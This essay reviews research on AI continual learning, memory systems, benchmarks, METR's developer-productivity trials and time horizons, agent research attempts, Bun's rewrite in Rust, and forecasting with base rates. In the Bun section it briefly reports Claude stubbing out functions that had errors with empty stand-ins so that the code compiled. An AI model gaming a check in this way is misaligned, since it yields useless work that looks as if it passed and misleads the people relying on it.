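Researchers call the missing ability continual learning, which means improving through experience while keeping useful older knowledge. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, agreed with Patel that it is important. A definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and others includes long-term memory.

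The third step is the weakest. Playing the saxophone is a physical skill, whereas a new employee can write down that a client hates email. Patel also concedes that models learn within a session. When he rewrote a model's bad paragraphs and showed it the results, its next suggestions improved, but it is difficult to keep that improvement after the session. In a reply under the essay, Ryan Greenblatt argued that something other than poor retention usually holds models back. In 2025 they did worse at software engineering than people who had only three hours, which is hardly enough time to learn a job.

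*When Memories Get Good* makes the main case for doing without continual learning. It argues that long context windows, good summaries and detailed documentation could together let a model work as if it were learning on the job. A commenter on *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* adds that a model can leave itself notes about where to look the next time it runs into a similar bug.

Long context windows alone can't yet hold the history of a long job. If a job produces 30,000 tokens of text a day, it fills a window of one million tokens in 33 days. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* says context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, which would soon solve this, but the largest windows seem to have grown much more slowly. Google reported results for a million tokens in 2024, and Anthropic's largest window in April 2026 was the same size.

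Patel also expected progress, and in 2025 he put even odds on AI learning white-collar work as easily as a person by 2032. A later essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast predicts gradual improvement, with human-level continual learning perhaps another five to ten years away.

### Notes, summaries and retrieval

Memory files, summaries and retrieval from past sessions work by putting text back into the context window. The weights stay the same, so a lesson helps only if the system saved it, finds it and applies it at the right moment.

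How well retrieval works depends heavily on how the software divides up and indexes past conversations. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *LongMemEval* that storing each exchange (a user's message and the reply) separately worked better than storing whole sessions. Reducing the exchanges to short facts lowered overall accuracy because it lost information. Keeping the full text and adding the facts to the index, as extra labels for the search to match, worked better.

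### A detail that a summary drops

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to manage its suppliers. In January the owner switches from Mill A to Mill B because a delivery from Mill A contained traces of sesame, and the bakery supplies a school where a pupil is allergic to it. The context window later fills up, and the harness replaces the conversation with a summary, which records that the bakery moved to Mill B in January and pays 8% more for flour. In June the owner asks the agent to cut costs, and it recommends going back to Mill A.

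Everything in the summary was true, but it left out the reason for the change. Patel reports a milder case from programming, in which Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, often reversed an improvement that it and Patel had worked out together, because the summary didn't include the reason for it.

A better summary would have mentioned the sesame, but no summary is guaranteed to keep every detail that might matter later. Suppose a history consists of 20 independent yes-or-no facts, and a summary has room for 10 yes-or-no answers. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible histories but only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible summaries, so an average of 1,024 histories share each summary. Any two of those histories differ in at least one fact. A model with only the summary can't tell which history is real, so it can't reliably answer a question about that fact.

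Real conversations contain a lot of repetition, so a model can shorten them somewhat without losing information. To shorten them further, it has to predict what future questions will be about. People forget details in the same way.

Keeping the original text prevents the loss, but the agent still has to look in the right place. A request to cut costs doesn't mention allergies. A search for everything about Mill A would have found the answer, so it would help if the summary at least said there was a reason for the change and where to find it.

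*Spatial Metaphors for LLM Memory* (2026) examines MemPalace, a system that stores past conversations, and gives some idea of how much compression can harm retrieval. With the original wording, a search returned a session containing the answer among its top five results for 96.6% of questions. With compressed text, this fell to 84.2%.

### Changing the weights

If a lesson changed the model's weights, the model wouldn't have to look it up. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* compares current models to people with amnesia who keep their old memories but can't form new ones.

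The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training badly damages old abilities. Researchers described the problem in neural networks as early as 1989. A network with only two weights is enough to show how it happens. The network takes two inputs and computes

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

The network has already learned to answer 2 when both inputs are 1, using w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1. It must now learn to answer 3 when the inputs are 1 and 0. Because the second input is zero, training on this new case changes only w₁, which rises to 3. The network now gets the new case right, but its answer to the old one has become 3 + 1 = 4. Weights of 3 and −1 would have satisfied both cases, but training on the new case alone couldn't produce them.

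One remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. Other methods discourage changes to weights that matter for old tasks, or freeze the original weights and train a small set of extra ones. Small updates are safer, but they may teach the model very little, and a day's work provides only a tiny amount of training data.

Test-time training adjusts a model while people are using it. Before the model answers a question, it tries to predict the words of a document it has just received, and a program uses the errors to change some of the model's weights. These changes help with continual learning only if the system keeps them afterwards. Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues proposed in 2025, lets different parts of a network change at different speeds, so the fast parts can learn new material while the slow ones preserve older knowledge.

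There is little evidence yet that such methods can replace notes. *MemOps* (2026) tested a system that temporarily writes a conversation into a small set of extra weights. The system helped slightly with recalling short facts but was poor at updating facts that had changed and at drawing conclusions from a series of events. This was only one implementation, so better ones may do much more.

### Questions about past conversations

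Wu, Wang and colleagues introduced LongMemEval, a test of 500 questions about simulated conversations between a user and an assistant. It covers five abilities, illustrated here with invented questions.

| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Extracting information | Which insurer did I say I use? |
| Combining sessions | How many concerts have I mentioned going to this year? |
| Updating a changed fact | Where do I live now? (The user has moved since first mentioning a city.) |
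| Reasoning about time | Did I buy the car before or after I changed jobs? |
| Abstaining | What is my cat called? (The user has mentioned only a dog.) |

Users in these conversations often reveal facts indirectly. For example, someone who has bought a car might ask for help with car insurance. The standard version of the test has about 115,000 tokens of conversation for each question, and a longer version has about 1.5 million.

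In August 2024, people tried 97 of the questions on ChatGPT with its memory feature, using much shorter histories of three to six sessions. ChatGPT running GPT-4o answered 57.7% correctly, while GPT-4o answered 91.8% correctly when it could read the whole history at once. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important information as the conversations continued.

Even without a memory system, GPT-4o did worse with longer input. It scored 87.0% when it received only the relevant sessions and 60.6% when it received all 115,000 tokens.

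Some recent scores are far higher. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026) reports 95.6% for its own system using GPT-5.5, and calls the test nearly saturated. But in *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026), the best memory system scored 65.6% with DeepSeek V4 Flash, slightly less than the 66.6% the same model scored by reading the full history. Scores on the same test can therefore differ by 30 points depending on the model and memory system.

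*ATANT v1.1* (2026) objects that a model with a large enough context window can pass LongMemEval without any memory system. The criticism is fair for the standard version, which fits easily into current windows. Reports of a memory system's score should therefore include the score of the same model reading the full history. *ATANT v1.1* makes the same objection to BEAM, a newer test, but BEAM's longest histories have ten million tokens, which is too long for most models. Another test, MemoryAgentBench, has 2,071 questions and texts averaging 285,000 tokens, which fit into current windows.

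Memory systems can be worthwhile even when they don't raise the score. In *ZenBrain* (2026), an older small model scored 52.2% with the full history and 47.7% with retrieved passages, which used less than a hundredth of the tokens.

High scores can also come from tuning a system to the test. MemPalace's developers first advertised that their search found the right session 100% of the time. They later replaced this figure with 98.4% on questions they had held out, and explained that they had reached 100% by inspecting specific wrong answers.

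LongMemEval is also limited because every answer is something somebody said in the conversations, as *Beyond Recall* (2026) points out. An assistant could get full marks without noticing that a user always rejects the cheapest option, which an experienced secretary would pick up without being told.

### Memory of a workplace

*LongMemEval-V2* (Wu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) presents a test closer to Patel's concern. A memory system receives records of an agent working on customised websites, including an online shop's administration pages and ServiceNow, which companies use to manage office requests. It must then supply the information needed to answer 451 questions about how those sites work. The longest histories contain about 500 records and 115 million tokens.

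Some questions are about "gotchas", recurring problems specific to one site. In these, an inexperienced worker sends a screenshot and asks for help. Other questions assume something that is true on most sites but false on this one. The best model scored only 14.1% without the records, so general knowledge doesn't help much.

The best system stores the records as files and has a programming agent search them. It averaged 72.5%, compared with 48.5% for the strongest ordinary retrieval method. Each search took about two minutes, which would be slow for an assistant answering a colleague.

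Gotchas were much harder. Even when GPT-5.4-mini received only the relevant records and could search them as files, it got 51.7% of these questions right, compared with 89.7% overall. Its main difficulty was therefore working out which lesson an experienced colleague would have drawn from the records, rather than finding them. GPT-5.4-mini is a small model, though, and a stronger one might do better.

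### Does experience improve the work?

An agent that remembers its past work may not do better for it. *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests systems on sequences of related problems in six fields, including sales forecasting, software and poker. In one sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. Its tables have obscure names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries. Halfway through, the database is reorganised, and some of what the agent has learned is no longer true.

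Each system also tackles every problem as if it were the first, with no memory. The improvement due to experience is

gain = (R_memory − R_fresh) / (R_max − R_fresh)

where R_memory is the average score with memory, R_fresh the average without it and R_max the highest possible score. If a system averages 0.5 without memory and 0.6 with it, and the maximum is 0.9, its gain is 0.1 / 0.4 = 25%.

| System | Model | Gain | Cost per run |
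|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the window | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% | $30.40 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | $38.60 |
| Mem0, which retrieves extracted memories | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% | $18.30 |
| Whole history in the window | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% | $18.40 |
| Notepad | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.2% | $31.50 |
| ACE, which keeps a playbook of lessons | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% | $62.80 |
| Notepad | GPT-5.4 | 7.8% | $14.30 |

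Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the whole history works better than dedicated memory systems. The table supports this for the notepad and ACE, but Mem0 did as well as the whole history with the same model. More worryingly, they also found that systems often stuck to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

Even a perfect learner couldn't reach a gain of 100% on the database task, because it would have to explore before it knew how the tables worked, so the gain of 25% is closer to the maximum than it sounds. The main results include no human scores, so we don't know how much an experienced analyst would gain. The comparison with a fresh start does show that the systems got something useful from experience.

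*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar comparison on machine-learning research. Agents had 30 minutes for each task, such as forecasting traffic, and either kept their files and conversation from earlier tasks or started fresh. The efficiency score is higher when agents find good solutions early.

| Agent's model | Change in efficiency with memory | Change in final result |
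|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | +21.3 | +0.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +20.9 | +7.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +7.5 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +6.1 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | +3.0 | +0.2 |

Experience mostly gave the agents a head start. A quarter of the way through, agents with memory led by an average of 24 points, but by the deadline their lead had shrunk to 1.2 points. The smaller efficiency gains are uncertain, because in three repeated runs with GPT-5.6 Sol the gain varied by up to 7.1 points, more than the model's average gain.

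Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of notes matters or whether having any notes is enough. On one series of tasks, agents started each session afresh and received their own notes from related tasks, notes from unrelated tasks, or none. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, relevant and irrelevant notes improved the final results by similar amounts, so some of the benefit may come from general advice that suits any task. Relevant notes could also do harm, as when very specific ones led Sonnet to keep using a weaker type of forecasting model.

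*Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a larger test of professional work, can't separate learning from general ability in this way. It has 120 tasks, each with five levels, and an agent must pass one level to reach the next. In one task, the agent lists the bug fixes that a chip design needs, then uses that list to diagnose a fault, repair the design, check its security and write to customers. Claude Opus 5 did best, passing 47.7% of levels when it could revise its work once after feedback.

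The agent passed the first level of 103 tasks but all five levels of only 28. This drop doesn't show that it failed to build on experience, because a task ended when the agent failed a level, so the number still running could only fall. Among the tasks that reached each later level, it passed 66% at level two, 69% at level three, 85% at level four and 70% at level five. These rates don't show that it learned either, because the tasks that got that far may have been easier. Running the same levels with the agent's memory erased would help to show whether it learned from earlier levels.

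Scores also depend on the harness. With the same six models, one harness averaged 28.2% and another 16.8%. Context management also has a large effect on scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test based on unfamiliar games. A low score can therefore reflect poor context management by the harness as well as poor learning by the model.

### Learning and looking things up

To distinguish learning from looking things up, testers need to use new cases of the same kind and include a condition where the system can't access its notes. Suppose an agent spends a month checking invoices for a firm with unusual rules, then gets 100 new invoices. A fresh copy of the agent handles 50 correctly, while the experienced agent handles 80 with its notes. Because the invoices are new, the experienced agent can't have looked up the answers, so its notes must contain something general.

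Testers can then take away the notes and the rest of the agent's saved history. If the agent's weights haven't changed, it is the same as the fresh copy and will get about 50 right. If the month's work has also changed its weights, it might get 70, and the extra 20 would come from learning that doesn't depend on notes. Testers should also repeat some unrelated tasks from before the month began, in case the new training damaged old abilities.

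An employer would care more about the 80 than the 70, because they would have no reason to take away an agent's notes. Withholding the notes matters for testing Patel's claim that writing can't convey most of what practice teaches. The best evidence for that claim would be if an agent with excellent notes stayed well below an experienced person, while a similar agent that updated its weights caught up. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems with fixed weights, as did Qin and colleagues, so neither comparison can settle whether Patel is right.

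## Field evidence from software projects and offices

Benchmark designers have to write down everything a task requires, because otherwise a capable person could fail it for lack of information. In real work, people leave out whatever their colleagues already know. One request in a software project read, "Currently the hierarchical bootstrapping does not reweight runs." A maintainer of the code handled it in 20 minutes, while an outside programmer spent 113 minutes on it and produced work that still needed changes.

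*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintainer (someone responsible for a piece of software), who may guess the cause of a bug from similar past bugs and go straight to the right file. The maintainer may also know whether the organisation would prefer a quick patch or a thorough repair.

Testing AI systems on ongoing projects shows how they handle unwritten context, which self-contained benchmarks leave out by design. But real jobs differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell whether missing context or something else caused a failure.

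### A trial with experienced programmers

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known field experiment of this kind between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the projects were about ten years old and had over a million lines of code.

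The programmers listed 246 real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they could use any tools they liked or none, and they mostly chose the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks took about two hours on average, and METR paid the programmers $150 an hour.

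The measure was the change in average completion time:

S = (average time with AI allowed) / (average time without AI) − 1

If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, S is +19%.

| Source of the figure | Change in time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | −39% |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Programmers' forecast before the tasks | −24% |
| Programmers' estimate after the study | −20% |
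| Measured result | +19% |

The programmers were slower with AI but believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%, but the gap between belief and measurement is large. That gap is a good reason to be careful with case reports, including historians' estimates of how much time a model saved them.

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five. Four were that the programmers were too optimistic about AI, they knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI's output was unreliable. The fifth was that the AI lacked unwritten knowledge of the code. One programmer compared the AI to a new contributor. Another described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving older versions of the software. He knew what data the program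 would receive, but found it very hard to convey this to the model in a prompt.

The trial doesn't show how much of the 19% came from missing context. The evidence for this explanation is what programmers said in interviews and notes, and Becker and colleagues warn that they had too little data to test the explanations separately. The measurements give it some support, because the slowdown was larger on familiar tasks, both those where programmers rated themselves as experienced and those they could do without looking anything up.

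But familiarity also makes a person faster alone, so AI can help them less even if it performs no worse. Suppose a maintainer needs 30 minutes to fix a bug alone, or 40 minutes to prompt a model and check its work. A newcomer needs three hours alone, or one hour with the model. AI increases the maintainer's time by 33% and cuts the newcomer's by 67%, although the model has the same information in both cases. The trial therefore compared AI assistance with an unusually strong alternative, which was work by people who already knew the answers to many of the questions that came up.

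An earlier trial had the opposite result on a task with almost no local context. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023) reports that programmers asked to write a simple JavaScript web server as quickly as possible were 56% faster with an AI assistant. Every programmer started from the same instructions, and similar servers were probably common in the model's training data. The two trials also used different models, people and tasks, so we can't attribute the difference in results to context alone.

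### Programmers who won't work without AI

METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with newer tools and more programmers, including ten of the original 16. METR (2026) estimates that these ten took 18% less time when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited programmers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include no effect.

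METR had trouble getting representative people and tasks. Its *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) calls the new data an "unreliable signal" of what AI tools do for productivity. Many programmers no longer wanted to take part if they might have to work without AI. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

Participants could still hold back tasks. One developer in the earlier trial explains in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he avoided submitting important or daunting tasks because the coin flip might have made him do them without AI. He also left out large, open-ended tasks. So this problem affected the earlier trial too, to some extent.

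Suppose a programmer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and makes no difference to the others, so it would reduce the total from 20 hours to 15, a saving of 25%. If the programmer withholds four of the five tasks where AI helps from the experiment, the total for the remaining six falls from 12 hours to 11, and the measured saving is about 8%.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to estimate the size of this bias. Its estimates of the speedup range from 5% to 25%, depending on the assumptions, compared with 6% in METR's overall estimate. Its author deliberately chose some values that favour high speedups, so 25% is closer to an upper limit than a best guess. METR, as quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, thinks AI probably sped programmers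 up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

The 2025 slowdown is therefore a finding about older tools. Programmers presumably still had plenty of unwritten knowledge in late 2025, so if those who returned for the follow-up became faster with AI, better tools must have made up for some of what the models weren't told. The follow-up results are too uncertain to show that this happened.

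### How a time horizon works

METR's other well-known measure, the time horizon, compares models with people by the length of the tasks they can do. Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, that range from a few seconds to many hours. They timed skilled people on most of the tasks and estimated the rest, then had models attempt them several times. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its chance of success to how long the task takes a person:

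p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If t equals h, then p = 1 / (1 + 1) = 50%, so the time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model runs, since a model may finish a two-hour task in a few minutes.

OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes in the 2025 paper. Horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If o3's was five times shorter, β is about 0.86, and the curve gives these results:

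| Time a person needs | o3's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 22 minutes | 80% |
| 110 minutes | 50% |
| 550 minutes | 20% |

Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer show how far apart the strongest models are.

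### Is a horizon the ability of a newcomer or an insider?

The people METR timed were skilled but new to each task. To see how much this mattered, Kwa and colleagues made six tasks from five recent issues in one of METR's own software projects. They compared the maintainers' times with those of outside contractors on four of these tasks.

| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Ratio | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
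| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 16 | 76 minutes |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 6 | 93 minutes |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 14 | 64 minutes |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 19 | 88 minutes |

Issue 8 is the request about bootstrapping, a way to estimate uncertainty by resampling data. The contractor's solution still needed changes, so a finished one would have taken even longer. On issue 9, the contractor worked on a slightly different version.

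Three models from 2024 also attempted the issues. Their success rates roughly matched what METR's curves predict when task length is measured by the contractors' times, but were much lower than the curves predict when it is measured by the maintainers' times. Issue 11 only required adding simple comments to ten files, which took a maintainer five minutes, but no model completed it in about 30 attempts. A model's horizon therefore seems to describe what a skilled newcomer can do in that time better than what an insider can do.

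One way to convert a 16-hour horizon into an insider's time is to divide it by the ratios in the table. Sixteen hours of a newcomer's work would then equal between about 50 minutes and three hours of an insider's.

Contractors took 64 to 93 minutes longer than maintainers on every issue, with an average of 80, which suggests a different conversion between their times. If learning the project takes a fixed 80 minutes, a task that takes a newcomer 16 hours would take an insider 14 hours and 40 minutes. The newcomer's relative disadvantage would shrink from very large on short tasks to barely noticeable on long ones.

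Four issues are too few to show which conversion is better, especially as three of them took the maintainer the same five minutes. Kwa and colleagues report another comparison, using SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems. Annotators had estimated how long each problem would take an engineer with a few hours' experience of the code. Contractors spent 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes on four problems rated at under 15 minutes. They took two to three hours on each of two problems rated at one to four hours, so they were not obviously slower than the estimates on the longer problems. This fits a fixed amount of extra time better than a constant ratio, though there were only six problems and the engineers' times were estimated, not measured.

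The time needed to learn a project's context is unlikely to be the same for every long project. A programmer can learn how to run a small project in an hour or so, but learning what a company's customers tolerate, or why an earlier redesign failed, takes much longer. Kwa and colleagues note that new employees often need weeks before they contribute much. The learning time probably depends more on how much unwritten knowledge the work requires than on how long the work takes.

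METR's main tasks mostly avoid this problem because their designers kept the required context low. A 16-hour horizon is therefore evidence that a model can often do a self-contained job that takes a skilled outsider two working days, but only weak evidence that it can do two days of an insider's ordinary work.

Models also differ from human newcomers in what they lack. The contractors sometimes didn't know the tools, and one asked what DVC, a program for managing data, was. The models knew the tools but had trouble with the wider context of the code. More textbook knowledge would have helped the contractors but probably done little for the models.

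### Messier tasks

Kwa and colleagues also examined whether their tasks were too tidy. They listed 16 features that make real work harder, such as a limited resource, an unfamiliar situation, a changing environment, or mistakes that can't be undone. Each feature added one point to a task's "messiness" score. The average task scored 3.2 and none scored above 8, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

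After allowing for task length, each extra point of messiness lowered the average success rate by about eight percentage points. For example, if models complete 60% of tasks that score 2, they should complete about 36% of tasks of the same length that score 5. This is a rough guide, because messiness explained only about a quarter of the variation that remained after length. It also can't extend to research papers, because an increase from 3 points to 12 would lower the success rate by 72 percentage points, which is impossible for any model that starts below 72%.

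The scoring also makes a weakness more likely to be found, since the team chose features that it expected to cause models trouble. Still, models improved at similar rates on the messier and tidier halves of the tasks. Between January 2023 and May 2025, success on tasks under an hour rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves. There was no sign that progress on messy tasks had stalled, at least up to a score of 8.

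Messiness is broader than missing context, because a limited budget is hard to manage even when it is fully explained. One failure, however, did involve how agents used information. In one task, agents were told in the instructions that a local file described how to use an interface, but they usually guessed the commands first and opened the file only after an error. Lack of access can't explain this, because the context was written down and the agents knew where to find it.

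### Office tasks with less explanation

OpenAI's *GDPval* covers a much wider range of office work than programming alone. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) built its tasks for 44 occupations in nine sectors of the American economy, basing them on the work of professionals with an average of 14 years' experience. In October 2025 they reported that the best models' work was approaching the experts' in quality.

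Patwardhan and colleagues also report that models did better when given more context about a task. A score on fully explained tasks therefore probably overstates how well a model would do with the brief notes colleagues often send each other.

But professionals from outside a firm would also do worse with less information, so a fair comparison would give them the same shortened prompts. Suppose a model's work is acceptable on 70% of full prompts and 50% of short ones, while the outsiders fall from 80% to 60%. Both drop 20 points, so the missing information is enough to explain the model's decline. If the outsiders fall only to 75%, they must be better at filling in what is missing. The comparison should also let both ask questions.

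*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) examines how much remote work AI can automate. Remote work relies less on unwritten context than office work does, because remote workers overhear less and already depend on written messages and shared files. If AI fails at remote work, missing context is therefore less likely to be the main reason. But success wouldn't show that AI could replace someone who has spent ten years in the same office.

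### Two research papers and half a million lines of code

Two reports published within weeks of each other in summer 2026 have very different conclusions about long projects. Agents failed to answer research questions in about a week in one report, but rewrote a large program in 11 days in the other.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the central questions from two unpublished papers on machine learning. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. The agent ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days for each question, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power. The researchers who wrote the two papers helped to draft the questions and set the budgets, then graded the results as if reviewing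 for a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Most researchers surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. The authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches.

But they rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had dropped promising ideas after small, weak experiments. One planned to spend up to 48 hours exploring three methods but settled on one after five hours. The other tried six approaches, rejected them all within 14 hours, and then argued that no solution of the kind it wanted could exist. Both agents spent less than half of their $3,000.

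Unwritten standards may explain part of this. Researchers learn from years of practice how much evidence a claim needs, and a conference's review form covers only some of that. However, the agents received many of the relevant criticisms in writing. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, including a copy of the model that saw only the finished paper. In one review, that copy called the test cases "hand-picked", a problem the human expert also criticised. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but never started again with a better design.

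This is good evidence that models do not weigh information well in decisions. Serious criticisms appeared in long lists alongside minor ones, and the agents gave both similar weight. The agents also broke clear written rules, including a page limit, which suggests that they did not use or retain the context they were given. Writing down more of what researchers know would not fix either problem.

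The study has weaknesses. It covers two questions, and the graders knew that AI had written the papers and had their own preferred answers. Peer review is also inconsistent. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments in which a second committee would have rejected about half of a conference's accepted papers. But bad luck is unlikely to explain scores this low with such specific complaints. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had similar failures, although that agent found a more realistic dataset and spent its whole budget in just over two days.

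There is no comparison with a person working under the same constraints. The original authors had months, and an outside researcher with six days might also have written a weak paper. Kirgis and colleagues argue that time wasn't the main obstacle, since the agents left resources unused. The unused resources support their view, but they don't show how well a newcomer would have done. Stronger models have also appeared since.

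*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the successful project. Bun is a program that runs code written in the JavaScript language. Jarred Sumner created it in another language, Zig, and by 2026 it had 535,496 lines of Zig code. He wanted to move it to Rust, a language whose compiler rejects many memory errors before a program can run. He estimated that this would take a small team of engineers a year. Using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, he did it in 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once.

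| | Research papers | Bun |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | A question and some background | A working program |
| Definition of success | A paper good enough for a leading conference | The same behaviour in another language |
| Feedback | AI reviews of each draft | Compiler errors and about a million checks in a test suite |
| Expert's role during the work | Almost none | Planning, monitoring and changing the process |
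| Result | Both papers rejected | Test suite passed on all six platforms |

Much of the project's context was already explicit in Bun's existing code. In METR's 2025 trial, one programmer had to protect a strange-looking line because he knew about an odd case from older versions. An agent that translates such a line faithfully preserves the behaviour without knowing why the line is there. The tests also helped, because each one recorded something a programmer had decided Bun must do. They were written in TypeScript, a relative of JavaScript, so Sumner could use the same tests before and after the change.

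Some important knowledge was still missing. Zig code doesn't state how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, but Rust requires that information. Before the translation, Sumner had agents trace how the program used its data and record their findings in a shared file. He also spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate common patterns, which produced a written guide. Then he tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. This preparation turned knowledge that had been implicit in the code or in Sumner's head into supplied context.

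Sumner also corrected the agents when they misunderstood the aim. When asked to get the program's parts to compile, Claude replaced some functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. This satisfied the literal request but would have been useless to anyone running Bun. Sumner changed the instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. He had decided at the start to translate everything at once because he had learned from an earlier manual port that this worked better. The agents therefore had continuing help from the person who probably knew the program best.

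The Rust version of Bun appears to work outside the tests. Sumner reports that Claude Code has used it since June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and sells the model he used, so independent evidence is useful. Willison (2026) examined his own copy of Claude Code and found a Bun version number that hadn't yet been publicly released, which supports the claim that Anthropic was shipping the new version. His finding doesn't show how many bugs remain or how easily people can maintain the code.

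Explicit context alone may not explain the difference, because Bun also had much clearer feedback, a stronger model and an expert who could step in. A compiler error identifies a particular line, but a researcher whose reviewer calls an experiment unconvincing has to think of a better one. Even with every relevant fact written down, the research would have required more difficult choices than the translation.

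Researchers could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. They could repeat a port like Bun's with the old code but without the tests, or with the tests but without an expert who steps in. For the research questions, they could give some agents the original authors' notes on failed approaches and on what would count as convincing evidence. Much better papers from those agents would mean that missing context was a large part of the problem, but if the agents still gave up on good ideas after one small experiment, the main problem would be their judgement.

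## Forecasts and court decisions made by models

It is hard to measure judgement by having experts grade research papers, because reviewers often disagree. Forecasts are easier to mark because the outcome eventually becomes known. They also help test the claim that models don't weigh information well in decisions, since a forecaster has to work out which parts of the past matter now, and how much. Court rulings require similar weighing, but no later event shows whether a ruling was right.

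### Base rates and analogies

People who use the past to make a decision usually rely on a base rate or an analogy. A base rate is how often something happened in similar cases, and an analogy is a comparison between the present and a single earlier case.

*Thinking in Time*, by Neustadt and May, discusses a decision that relied heavily on an analogy with the flu pandemic of 1918. Early in 1976 a young soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of swine flu, and others at the base caught it. Scientists thought that a similar virus had caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed tens of millions of people. President Ford announced a plan to vaccinate every American. No pandemic followed, and officials suspended the programme in December after reports linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. By then more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

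For 1976 and 1918, Neustadt and May's list of likenesses and differences might look like this:

| Likenesses | Differences |
|---|---|
| The virus was of a swine type | Nobody had found it spreading outside the base |
| It killed a healthy young man | It had killed only one person |
| It passed between soldiers in a crowded camp | No world war was moving millions of soldiers around |
| Most younger people had no immunity to it | Doctors had antibiotics for the pneumonia that often follows flu |

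The list shows that the analogy rested mostly on the type of virus, though it doesn't produce a probability. The 1918 pandemic was so terrible because the disease spread quickly and killed many people, and neither had happened in 1976.

A base rate gives a number to start from. Flu pandemics began in 1918, 1957 and 1968, so there were three in the 58 years from 1918 to 1975, or about 5% a year. Choosing which cases to count also takes judgement. An official could have counted only years when a new strain infected several people, which would probably have given a higher figure, but in 1976 hardly anyone had records of such strains except those that had caused a pandemic.

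### Scoring a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score. For a question with a yes-or-no answer, it is

B = (f − o)²

where f is the probability the forecaster gave and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecaster's overall score is the average across all questions, and lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a forecaster in 1976 starts from a 5% base rate for a pandemic. She raises her estimate to 15% because a new strain has passed between people, then lowers it to 10% after several weeks without a case outside the army base. No pandemic follows, so she scores (0.10 − 0)² = 0.01. An official who estimates 60% from the 1918 pandemic scores 0.36.

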